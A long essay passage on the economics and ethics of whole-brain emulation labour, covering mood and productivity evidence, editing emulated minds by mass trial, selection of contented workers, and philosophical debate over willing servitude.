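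Fenoaltea also compared how much damage a careless or malicious slave could do. He estimated that an American slave worked with about $200 of property they could ruin, a quarter of what an average slave cost. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements in a slave's care were worth at least as much as the slave. He thought this helped explain why closely supervised gangs worked less well on ancient plantations than in the Americas.

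Other historical work supports part of the pattern. Versiani (2007), in *"Soft" Slavery in Brazil*, argues that coercion raised output mainly in large-scale agriculture, and that owners of only a few slaves tended to prefer positive incentives. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and Information*, attributes the use of rewards to what masters couldn't observe. Masters rewarded and freed slaves more often in jobs where the slave knew much more about the work than the master did.

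If masters offered rewards because they couldn't tell how well a slave was working, that reason mostly disappears for an owner of many identical copies of an emulation, but if the reason was that fear makes people think badly, it still applies for as long as emulations think like people.

In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that resentful workers find hidden ways to hurt their employers, that unhappy workers depress colleagues and customers, and that threats of pain cause stress, which makes it harder to think clearly. These effects matter more in complex jobs, where workers have more choices to make. His argument is convincing for emulations whose minds are still close to human. But an employer who could edit a worker's mind might remove her resentment and keep her fear, and then sabotage would no longer be a reason to treat her well.

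Rewarding workers doesn't necessarily make them happy. A Roman slave who kept careful accounts in the hope of buying his freedom might have been wretched the whole time. The anxious worker in Bostrom's grim case doesn't need an overseer to threaten her. She might be a conscientious person who feels sick at the thought of missing an error, as some very good lawyers presumably do. The history of slavery is fairly good evidence that torture is a poor way to get careful work, but it is much weaker evidence that worry is.

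### How far the human evidence reaches

These findings all concern unedited people with lives outside work, and most compare moods within the ordinary human range. An investor would look for the most productive setting, which could lie well outside that range.

Finding that unhappy people work more when they become a little happier would not show that the most productive mood is a happy one. Suppose moods are scored from −10 for agony to 10 for bliss, with zero as neutral. A researcher who made unhappy people a little happier would find that they did more work if output rose steadily all the way to 10, but also if it peaked at 1 and then fell. She might even find this if output peaked at −2, provided the people she studied had started at −5.

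Workers in the BT study gave an average answer of 2.6 on the five-point happiness scale, and the face they chose most often was the saddest one. The result is therefore better evidence that misery reduces sales than that joy maximizes them. It also shows that a profitable company can employ many unhappy people even if happier ones would sell more. Making human workers happier costs money and may not succeed, but an employer who could make emulations happier by changing a setting would face neither problem.

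Another problem is that the BT study compared each worker's good weeks with her own bad weeks, and the experiments changed people's moods only briefly. People might work harder only when they feel better than usual. If so, an emulation who felt wonderful every day would not get more work done because of it.

A worker's motivation may depend on the difference between how success and failure feel. If so, an emulation for whom finishing a contract feels like 9 and botching it feels like 7 might work just as hard as one for whom they feel like 1 and −1, so a highly productive emulation could also be a happy one. Investors would have no reason to prefer either, and the choice could depend on the emulation's own wishes, the law, or a mildly kind employer. Employers might also neglect the emulation's mood, since they would gain nothing by checking it.

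If happiness did reduce output slightly, a free emulation might still be able to be somewhat happy and cover its costs. The contract lawyer in the earlier example brings in $1,150 a year, of which $1,100 goes to hardware and training. If a contented version of her drafted 2% fewer contracts, she would earn $23 less and still have $27 left over. If contentment reduced her output by more than about 4%, she could no longer cover her costs. At true subsistence, with nothing left over, any reduction would put her in that position. The size of the difference therefore matters as much as its direction, and no experiment on humans comes close to measuring a 4% difference in output between permanent moods in minds designed for a job.

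### If moods can't be set

If engineers never learn to adjust moods precisely, emulations' welfare would depend on how an ordinary human mind would feel in these conditions. The view that most emulations would have lives worth living relied partly on the claim that poor people's lives are usually good. There is now some direct evidence on that claim from people with very little money.

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. Many were Indigenous, and all the communities depended directly on nature through farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study period, and the researchers estimated that incomes at most sites were less than $1,000 per person a year. On a scale from 0 to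 10, people rated their life satisfaction at 6.8 on average. The lowest site average was 5.1, and four sites averaged above 8, which is as high as in the richest countries.

By comparison, in the Gallup World Poll no country with less than $4,500 of output per person averaged above 5.5. But Gallup asks a different question, in which people place their lives on the steps of an imaginary ladder, and people tend to give lower answers to it. When the surveys were last compared, the gap was about one point for the same countries, and it tends to be larger where incomes are low. Taking a point off 6.8 leaves 5.8, so the wording of the question could explain much of the difference, though it could hardly explain the sites that averaged above 8.

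*Happy just because*, a smaller study, found less striking results. People in three Indigenous societies rated their life satisfaction slightly above neutral, and those who were satisfied often gave no detailed explanation. The researchers warn that people in different cultures express happiness differently, so a questionnaire may not measure the same thing everywhere.

These surveys are good evidence against the assumption that people with hardly any money must be unhappy. They are weaker evidence about emulations, which would be short of time rather than money. Within the 19 sites, household wealth explained only about 5% of the differences in satisfaction, while wealth and village together explained 35%. Galbraith and colleagues don't know exactly what made some villages more satisfied than others, but they point to earlier research on family, trust, freedom and time in nature. An emulation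 who worked twelve hours a day might have some of these. A copy made for a single afternoon's work would have almost none, although she would remember having had them.

Life satisfaction also differs from hedonic state. A person can be satisfied with a life of hard work because she is proud of it, even if she feels tired and worried most of the day.

### What experts expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the closest thing to a poll on this subject. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, cognitive scientists, professional forecasters, and researchers on AI and on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked whether the combined welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one was created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative)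 through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive).

Of the 52 people who answered, 20% expected the total to be negative. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, so the group leaned only slightly positive.

Some respondents who expected positive welfare gave Bostrom's hopeful reason, that happier minds might be more productive, more stable or easier to sell. Others thought developers might deliberately design minds to be happy, training might link success with pleasant experience, or digital minds could alter themselves to avoid suffering. On the negative side, respondents expected users to treat digital minds as tools, developers to optimize for usefulness and ignore welfare, and many minds to spend their time on monotonous work. Some thought training might be painful.

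The survey covers all digital minds and asked respondents to assume that the first would be an AI system produced by machine learning, not an emulation. Some of the reasons apply differently to emulations. Painful training would matter less, because one emulation could train and then be copied thousands of times, although each copy would remember the training. Monotony might matter more, because an emulation would start with a human capacity for boredom, which an AI system might lack.

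Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds were important. Even a representative group would have had no emulations to observe and no better evidence about their moods than the studies of human workers. Total welfare could also be positive while many minds had bad lives, if enough others were doing well.

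## Editing emulated minds to make them work better

An employer could use trial and error to find changes that make an emulation more productive, even if he had no idea how her brain produces moods, concentration or loyalty. Hanson noted in 1994 that experimenters could run an emulation repeatedly from the same starting point. Suppose an employer gives one copy of the contract lawyer the digital equivalent of a drug, leaves another copy alone, and sets both to work on the same contracts for a week. Any large difference in their work almost certainly comes from the drug. Medical researchers never get such a clean comparison, since even identical twins have lived different lives.

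### Editing by mass trial

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a group of emulations could improve its members' performance. The group would make thousands or millions of copies from one snapshot, train them in different ways, and test them all. It would use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest to free their hardware. It could use the same method to test software changes that imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or different genes.

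Shulman expects most altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to work better. Searching for those few is practical only for a group that can delete the failed copies. He thinks this would favor what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims.

Small gains could add up quickly. Suppose each round of trials lasts a subjective week and yields a change that raises output by 2%. If the gains multiply, the lawyer does twice as much work after 35 rounds. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective week takes about ten minutes, so all 35 rounds would take about six hours.

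Hanson expects engineers to understand brains too poorly to find many useful edits. In 1994, however, he suggested that crude methods, such as drugs "or even torture," might change emulations' values faster if experimenters could keep rerunning the same mind. He didn't advocate this, but he expected that someone would do it if it worked. He hoped that human values already varied enough for employers to find the workers they wanted without such methods.

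Ignorance about the brain is a weaker obstacle than Hanson assumes, because Shulman's method doesn't require anyone to know why a change works. But many helpful changes must exist, and it must be possible to combine them. Brains have been evolving for a very long time, so there may be few easy improvements left. However, our ancestors had to save energy, fight infections and watch for predators, and an emulated lawyer does not. The edits most likely to work are therefore those that sacrifice something our ancestors needed but that isn't useful in an emulation's job.

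### Sleep, boredom and distraction

Sleep is an obvious target. If the lawyer works twelve subjective hours a day, sleeps eight and has four to herself, removing her need for sleep would give her employer the same work for a third less hardware. It might also be harmless, since a hedonist would hardly mind losing dreamless sleep, and few people want sleep for its own sake or would list it among the things that make life good. However, removing only the feeling of tiredness might leave her thinking worse and worse without knowing why. Competition would also tend to turn any hours she saved into more work.

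An emulated lawyer reading her thousandth lease gets bored and skims. Removing her boredom would make her more careful and her days more pleasant, so a hedonist would probably welcome the edit, and she might well ask for it herself. An objective list theorist would be more worried, because boredom is part of what drives people to learn new things and leave unrewarding jobs. Without it, she might read leases for a hundred years without thinking of doing anything else.

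An edit to reduce distraction would keep an emulated worker's mind on her work. Most people who have wasted an afternoon wish they could concentrate better, and being absorbed in work is often enjoyable. But she might also stop daydreaming and fail to notice when a colleague is upset, which matters if friendship is good in itself.

Some evidence on whether such an edit would raise output comes from stimulants, which students and office workers already take to concentrate. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy young adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. In each session, the volunteers tried to pack the most valuable combination of 10 or 12 items into an imaginary knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

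The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack, although modafinil's effects on effort were too small to rule out chance. The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best answer, but the average value of their answers fell slightly, and each move achieved less. Bowman and colleagues found that the first full knapsack people tried was more random on the drugs. Volunteers who had achieved more per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, while weaker ones tended to rise above it.

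An employer who judged edits by how hard the copies worked would therefore choose badly. The edits could also make the copies worse, because he would be starting with an excellent lawyer, and the strongest performers were the ones the drugs harmed.

That result was for one kind of puzzle after a single dose, and stimulants do better on some other tests. Reviews summarized in *The impact of neuroscience on society* found that amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people remember what they have learned on later tests. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that the drug had no effect on a wide range of mental abilities but did make people feel better. An employer who cared only about output would discard an edit that made an emulation feel better without improving its work.

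These are also averages across people who took the same drug, while Shulman's trials would look for the rare change that helps a particular mind, so disappointing drugs are only weak evidence that the search would fail. They are better evidence that improving one ability can damage another, as experiments with weak electric currents also show. According to *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh found in 2013 that stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn about numbers but made what they learned less automatic, while stimulating another area did the opposite. Employers of emulations could avoid some of these trade-offs by using one setting for training and another for work.

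### Family, loyalty and fear of deletion

Ten thousand copies of the contract lawyer might all miss the husband who stayed with the original. Weakening their attachment to him would spare them grief that would otherwise interfere with their work. In 1994, Hanson thought the desire to have children might be the hardest value to change in emulations, and that new children would usually be a poor investment compared with more copies of adults. An employer might therefore want to edit that desire too.

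A hedonist could approve of both edits if the copies felt better afterward. A desire theorist's answer would depend on whether to count the lawyer's desires from before the edit or after it. Many parents would refuse a pill that stopped them from missing their children, even if they knew they would never see their children again. An objective list theorist would say that the copy had lost one of the best things in her life and could no longer see why it mattered.

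Loyalty would save employers money on supervision and let them trust copies with secrets. Shulman describes how a group could check for loyalty by giving copies exhaustive psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and observing their software directly. Some emulations might want their copies edited for loyalty. A woman who makes two copies and cares equally about both will get more of what she wants if the copies care equally about each other.

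Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that evolution and culture have long been adapting human minds to work in loyal teams, so making people still more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He also thought ordinary contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wanted from loyalty. For example, copies could agree in advance that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for hardware. This seems right for promises a court can enforce. But a contract is much less useful against a copy who secretly passes her employer's files to a rival, so an employer would still have a reason to edit copies for loyalty.

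The loyal lawyer might be happy, since working for a cause one believes in often feels good. Her desires would also be satisfied whenever her employer's were. But he would have chosen her desires for his own benefit, and she would have lost much of her control over her own life.

Emulations who fear deletion resist it, or at least spend time worrying about it. Removing the fear would clearly help an emulation on a hedonist's account, and a desire theorist could add that deletion would no longer frustrate her wish to go on living. For an objective list theorist, however, the edit would not replace whatever deletion took from her. It would also remove a reason to treat her well, because an emulation who doesn't mind being erased can't bargain for much by threatening to quit.

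### A woman with almost no pain or fear

A few people are born with something close to such an edit. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a Scottish woman who needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had inherited two genetic changes that appear to weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical the body makes. Her blood anandamide level was 70% higher than that of the people the researchers compared her with.

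She was talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent traffic accident. But she had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning, and one of her hips had deteriorated badly without hurting.

This is encouraging for a hedonist, because it suggests that a person can have a family and an active life without most pain and anxiety. An emulation with a virtual body could avoid the burns too. But the woman also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence, which would be a serious problem for a lawyer. Her genes may not be the cause, since this is one person and many people her age forget words. However, Habib and colleagues note that studies of weakened FAAH, mostly in mice, have also found poor short-term memory. An employer might therefore reject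 the edit even though it made workers happy.

Her case also shows how hard it can be to reproduce a good state of mind on purpose. Drug companies had already tried to relieve pain by blocking the same enzyme, but their trials failed, and one of the drugs caused an acute neurological disorder.

### What breeding for output did to farm animals

Animal breeders have run something like Shulman's trials for decades, though they choose among natural variants rather than altering brains directly. They measure output, breed from the best animals and kill the rest, usually without knowing how the animals' bodies produce the improvement. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, call this "a black box technique."

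It has been very effective. Between 1960 and 1996, the growth rate of chickens raised for meat went from 10 to 45 grams a day. But when researchers compared a commercial strain from 1991 with a line that dated from 1957 and had not been bred for growth, they found large differences in health:

| At six weeks | 1957 line | 1991 commercial strain |
|---|---|---|
| Had died | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Had abnormal cartilage in the shinbone | 1.2% | 47.5% |

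The two lines came from different populations, so growth may not explain the whole gap. According to *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, a more recent review, breeding for growth has changed the birds' weight, shape and proportions together, so growth alone may not cause their lameness.

The change in appetite is closer to an edit of the mind. Breeders wanted heavier chickens, and the birds they chose seem to have a damaged satiety mechanism in the brain, so they eat until their gut is full. Rauw and colleagues explain such side effects by a limited supply of resources. If an animal puts more energy into growth, it has less left for fighting disease or coping with stress. This explanation may not apply to an emulation, since she wouldn't have a fixed food supply and her owner could rent more hardware. But people who choose by output alone may still damage whatever they don't measure.

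Output may also hide the damage. *Welfare in farm animals from an animal-centred point of view* (Huber, 2024) reports that modern hens lay 13 to 17 times their own weight in eggs over their working lives. Many develop fatty livers or broken breastbones, but these don't always reduce how many eggs they lay. An employer who judged the lawyer only by her contracts could miss similar problems.

Breeders do correct some side effects. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge service, dairy cows' falling fertility became apparent around 2000, and breeders then gave more weight to health and reproduction. But an infertile cow costs a farmer money, so this is weak evidence that breeders would correct a problem that harmed only the cow. Rauw and colleagues estimate that redirecting a breeding program takes five to ten years. Employers of emulations could go back to an earlier snapshot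 the same day, though that wouldn't heal the damaged copy.

### Counting the trial copies

A fair account of a successful edit has to include the copies on which it was tested, as well as the resulting worker, who would be the focus of most reports. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that random changes to things people value are likely to be bad, because many things have to go right at once. This fits Shulman's expectation that most trials would fail.

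Suppose an employer runs 10,000 trial copies of the contract lawyer for a week to test edits. Of these, 8,000 end up impaired and feel −5 on average on the earlier scale from −10 (agony) to 10 (bliss), while the other 2,000 feel 1, as the lawyer normally does. One edit works, and the employer applies it to a million workers, who each feel 0.1 points better.

| Group | Number | Points each | Total for one week |
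|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired trial copies | 8,000 | −5 | −40,000 |
| Unharmed trial copies | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Workers who gain | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

The trial's total is −38,000, which the workers' gain offsets in less than three days. If finding the edit took 35 such trials, the workers' gain would offset them in about 13 weeks. In a simple sum, the effect on the final workers therefore matters much more than the trials, provided that enough people use the edit for long enough. If the edit instead made each worker feel 0.1 points worse, the harm to workers would exceed the harm of a single trial within three days and keep growing.

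The employer leaves both out of his calculation. If hardware costs $1,000 a year per copy, the trial costs him about $190,000. An edit that raised his workers' output by 1% would be worth $11.5 million a year until his rivals found it too. At that rate, the trial would pay for itself in about six days, whether or not the edit made anyone feel better.

Adding up points may also be the wrong way to judge the trial. The 8,000 impaired copies get none of the benefit, and anyone who thinks people have a right not to be used this way would object no matter how many workers gained. Sotala and Gloor describe another common view, that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. On that view, a single trial copy in agony could make the whole search wrong. The copies would remember agreeing to take part, but unlike most volunteers in drug trials, an impaired copy might be unable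 to ask to stop.

The employer could prevent much of this suffering by pausing each impaired copy after an hour instead of a week. The total for those copies would then be about −240 instead of −40,000, and he would save on hardware. But an hour isn't long enough to detect an edit that causes madness after ten years, so he would also want to run some copies for much longer.

### Why competitors might adopt risky edits

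Shulman argues that competition could force a clan to take these risks with its own members even if it didn't want to. At subsistence wages, a clan that fell behind might not be able to pay for its hardware, so edits that raise output could spread even if they make insanity or a change of values more likely.

Suppose an edit makes the contract lawyer 10% more productive but drives one copy in 20 insane, so that it does no work. The clan that uses the edit gets 4.5% more work from the same number of copies. If competition passes this gain on to clients, an unedited copy who used to bring in $1,150 a year now brings in about $1,100. That covers her hardware and training but eliminates the $50 she used to have left over. If a rival found a slightly better edit, she would have to accept it, live on savings or stop running. A ban on such edits could protect her only if it also covered her competitors.

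The argument is weaker for edits that nobody has tested, because testing could be fast and cheap. At a million times human speed, the top of Hanson's range, ten subjective years pass in about five minutes. Running 100 copies for ten years each would cost $1 million, less than a thousandth of what a million contract lawyers bring in each year. A clan that skipped the test to save five minutes would foolishly risk its whole workforce, since every copy would have the same fault. Competition would therefore mostly spread edits whose dangers the clan knew about and could tolerate. It would do little to stop an edit that made workers miserable without changing their output, and the long tests would themselves harm some of the copies tested.

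Edits that change values are harder to catch, because the leaders who approve each new version would probably have received the earlier edits. A leader who had been made more loyal and less fearful might see nothing wrong with pushing her copies further in the same direction. The clan could occasionally run an unedited snapshot of its founder and ask what she thought of the edited copies. But if she was horrified, the clan would have to give up some output to satisfy her, and a rival that skipped this check could charge its clients less.

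## Selecting contented workers, and whether their contentment counts as welfare

An employer who could not edit minds could still end up with a very unusual workforce by copying the few people who already wanted what he was offering. This selection changes who makes up the population without altering any individual worker's mind.

### How one person in a thousand fills a trade

Investors who lend money to make copies of people do best by lending to capable people who ask for little. Once competition has pushed pay down close to the cost of hardware, a small difference in what two people ask for can determine whose copies are worth making.

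Suppose a company scans 1,000 contract lawyers who are equally good at the job (the figures here are invented). 999 of them would refuse to make a copy that earned less than $5,000 a year, because they want time for friends and hobbies. The other loves drafting contracts, wants little else, and would agree at $1,150. While the wage is above $5,000, all of them make copies at the same rate, and by the time it falls to $5,000, each clan has 100 lawyers, for a total of 100,000.

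At that point 999 clans stop adding copies. A lender can still make up to $3,850 a year from one more copy of the lawyer who loves drafting, so he keeps funding her copies until the wage falls to $1,150. If clients would hire 400,000 lawyers at that wage, and all the earlier workers stay on, her clan grows to 300,100. Its share of the trade rises from 0.1% to 75%, even though no lawyer's preferences have changed. That share would rise further as workers from the other clans retired.

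However, Hanson noted in 1994 that the members of a large clan think alike, which could be a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity, so several clans might survive in those trades. He thought contract law was more likely to favor standardized workers, partly because they could build a reputation more easily.

An employer can't tell from a low asking price why a worker asks for so little. One lawyer might love the work, another might think she deserves no better, and a third might be so afraid of not existing that she would accept anything. If all three draft equally good contracts for the same low price, a lender has no reason to prefer the one who loves the work.

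Someone could select for happiness directly. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, recommended that the first person to be emulated should be passive, averse to conflict and happy over a long period. They recommended this for safety, because they expected the emulation to become far more intelligent than any human. But they also cited research finding that people who value achievement, stimulation and making their own choices tend to be happier. An employer who screened for obedience might therefore miss some of the happiest candidates.

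### Caplan's robot-like workers

Caplan thinks selection undermines most of what Hanson says about emulation culture. Hanson bases his predictions about how emulations would live on how humans live, but he also says employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. If they did, he argues, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth. At Econlib, he calls it "silly" to talk about emulations' love lives and religion.

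Docility would also save money. Caplan (2016) points out that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them submit, while an owner of emulations could start with someone submissive. In another post, Caplan (2016) compares emulations to farm animals bred for docility and says that a large majority would have "little human personality."

Hanson challenged Caplan to check randomly chosen pages of *The Age of Em*. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports that Caplan picked 23 claims and judged the book 80% wrong. Hanson set aside four, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or hadn't reached a verdict, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be almost literally robot-like. He expected them never to disagree with each other, to form groups only when ordered to, and to be upset only by disappointing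 their masters. So in this small sample, about a third of the 19 claims depended on what sort of person employers would copy.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that workers have always varied in how long they work and how much they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we can still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. An emulation who worked twelve hours every day would work 84 hours a week. This is a good answer to the claim that long hours alone would make emulations alien, but it answers Caplan less well, because the averages describe whole populations and he is talking about the most submissive few.

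Hanson also doubts that docility makes workers more valuable. He reported on Overcoming Bias that psychologists class docility as part of passivity, which correlates with agreeableness, a useful trait in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. He found no data on whether slave buyers paid extra for docility, but he did find that buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which suggests that they cared about something similar.

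Hanson writes in *Alexander on Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He gives the example of Scott Alexander, who works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson argues that breaks make people more productive, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that workers who build relationships often do better than those who only complete tasks. Peter McCluskey added in a comment on Caplan's post that a human owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four subjective years at a time. Workers left alone that long would need judgment of their own.

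These are good reasons to think that productive emulations would have personalities, but whether employers would choose them also depends on price. Suppose a more demanding lawyer drafts 10% more contracts than the contented one. She brings in $1,265 a year instead of $1,150, so she can compete only if she wants no more than $115 of extra pay, enough for about six weeks of running time. In research or management, where one person can be worth several others, employers would accept far more expensive tastes. In routine work, Caplan's workaholics seem quite likely to get the jobs.

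Even so, Caplan goes too far in concluding that humble workers would have hardly any personality. A person can love her job and hate arguments, and still be devout, funny or in love with a colleague. Selection for cheap, willing workers might make emulation culture narrower than Hanson expects without eliminating it.

Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that because scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned must have expected decent treatment, unless someone killed them against their will. This is some evidence that the first emulations would not be outright slaves, but much weaker evidence that they would not be humble, since a humble person may not expect much.

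### The case that these workers live well

Suppose Caplan is right about contract law, and most contract lawyers are copies of a woman who loves drafting and wants little else. Philosophers who ask whether such a life is good for the worker have mostly discussed robots.

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defended building robots that want to serve. At the time, the few others who had written about the idea mostly considered it a new form of slavery. Petersen's argument is about robots that are people in every morally relevant sense. They could enjoy freshly folded laundry the way we enjoy a good meal. He argues that nothing about laundry is unpleasant in itself, and that it is hard to see why letting someone pursue her passion would be wrong just because it also helps us.

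Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* develops this with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which makes people to order. One button makes an ordinary baby. Others make someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy, and someone who wants to look after your children in particular. Petersen argues that natural selection could one day produce a person with exactly the same desires as the mathematics lover or the helper, and that it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to her. He then asks how it could be wrong to build her exact duplicate.

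He also compares these people to Labrador retrievers. Breeders made Labradors enjoy fetching because it was useful to humans, but the dogs do want to fetch, and they are better off when they can. A designed person also wouldn't have to act on every desire. Gandhi could reason himself out of acting on his hunger, and she could do the same with her love of laundry.

The argument is more convincing about welfare than about right and wrong. If two people are exactly alike and live in the same way, it is hard to see how one could be happier or get more of what she wants. But their makers may not have acted equally well, just as two people can have identical scars even though one had an accident and the other was attacked.

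Petersen's argument is also stronger when applied to the lawyer than to his robots, because nobody designed her. She loved drafting before anyone scanned her, none of her desires go unmet at work, and no one changed her against her will.

### Learning to want less

People in bad circumstances often stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't change his tastes on purpose, and may not notice that they have changed. Elster argued that how well a society satisfies such desires is a poor measure of whether it is good.

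In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, a survey near Calcutta asked people about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, while hardly any of the widows did, although widows were usually worse off. The economist Amartya Sen thought the widows had learned not to regard their own suffering as worth mentioning.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who had spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. Men there could move up to skilled, better-paid work and women could not, but Jayamma had not complained because she accepted that as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that we should judge such a life partly by what the person is able to do and be, including whether she can stay healthy, play, form friendships and plan her own life.

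This is a serious objection to any economy that selects workers for asking little, because hardship is one way people learn to ask for little. A lender looking for cheap lawyers might well find someone like Jayamma. Her copies would keep her low expectations and have no one else to advise them on what to expect, since most of their colleagues would also be copies of her.

But plenty of people who love their work have had every chance to do something else. Elster suggested that necessity can't have shaped a desire if the person is also free not to act on it. Someone could give an emulation that freedom by starting a copy of the lawyer from her snapshot, giving it a year of leisure with friends and money, and seeing whether it wanted to go back to drafting. By the figures used earlier, this would cost about $1,000 in hardware and take less than nine hours at a thousand times human speed. One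 year might not undo habits that took decades to form, but the trial would be much better evidence than asking her while she was at work. If an employer refused to allow it, we would have some reason to suspect that the copy wouldn't want to go back.

### The blind chickens

In 2008, the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed a similar puzzle about farm animals. Researchers had found that hens with a hereditary form of blindness coped better with crowding than sighted hens. They seemed less stressed and injured each other less by pecking. If farmers are going to keep hens in crowded sheds anyway, blind hens seem likely to suffer less. Most people find this solution repulsive, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. No hen loses her sight, because hens of this strain are born blind, and a particular blind hen could never have been sighted.

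Part of the repulsion probably comes from comparing the blind hen with a sighted hen in a farmyard. The blind hen is better off than a sighted hen in the same shed, at least in how she feels. The contented lawyer's case looks similar. She is clearly better off than a copy of someone who hates contracts and has to draft them for twelve hours a day, but she may be worse off than a lawyer who works six hours and spends the rest of the day with friends.

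The relevant comparison depends on whether better conditions are possible. At true subsistence, nobody could afford to pay the lawyer for six hours of leisure, so the realistic choice is between contented and discontented workers. Above subsistence, an employer might choose contented workers to avoid improving the job. Hens that peck each other cost the farmer money, which gives him a reason to build bigger sheds. Likewise, bored lawyers make mistakes or leave, which gives their employer a reason to treat them better. If he can replace them with people who never get bored, he loses one of his reasons to improve conditions.

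The lawyer may also still have an ability that the hens lack, since someone who prefers drafting to company can usually make friends if she wants to. The two cases are more alike if employers look for people who can't form attachments or can't feel bored.

### Self-respect and willing servitude

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe whose makers designed it to delight in a fatal dive into the sun to collect data. The probe gets what it wants and enjoys it. They object that its makers designed it to value its own life far too little. They argue that any AI with the moral standing of a person should appreciate its own worth, and should be free to explore other values and reject the ones its makers gave it.

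On this view, a lawyer who accepts $1,150 because she loves drafting may have nothing wrong with her, but one who accepts it because she thinks her time matters less than her client's is mistaken about her own value, even if she is cheerful. The two might behave identically until an employer cheated them, when the lawyer with self-respect would be angry and the other might apologize.

In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales objects even to a very favorable version of servitude. The AI servants he imagines are as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving, can leave whenever they want, never have to do anything immoral, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning roughly their ability to govern themselves.

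Bales gives two reasons, the first of which concerns what the servants want. If a servant vacuums only because someone else wants a clean room, and cooks only because someone else wants to eat, her desires all depend on other people's. Bales compares her to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The servant is worse off than the wife in this respect, since even the most servile human has some independent desires.

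Bales's other reason is that the maker gave the person her desires to serve the maker's own interests. He thinks this is a problem even if she wants only to do laundry and never thinks about whom it helps. Everyone's desires have outside causes, though, and he doubts that he would lose any autonomy by learning that a god had designed him.

Bales and Petersen disagree mainly about whether a person's autonomy depends on her history. Bales uses a story by Alfred Mele about two students. Ann is naturally hardworking. Beth is not, so the dean hypnotizes her until her mind is like Ann's in the relevant respects. Most people think that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now want the same things. If that is right, Petersen can't show that a designed person is autonomous by pointing out that she is identical to one produced by evolution. Someone who thinks autonomy depends only on what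 a person is like now can side with Petersen, and Bales admits that his assumption that history matters is controversial.

Bales claims only that impaired autonomy is a reason against creating willing servants, and other reasons might outweigh it. His argument is also about whether to create them, so it doesn't settle how to treat servants who already exist.

### Choosing, shaping and altering

An employer could get a lawyer who loves drafting by choosing someone who already does, by shaping a new mind to love it, or by altering a mind that doesn't. These objections apply differently to each method.

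| Objection | Choosing | Shaping | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship taught her to want little | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| She undervalues herself or wants only to please | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Her employer gave her these desires for his own benefit | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| The change overrode what she wanted before | No | No | Yes, unless she agreed |

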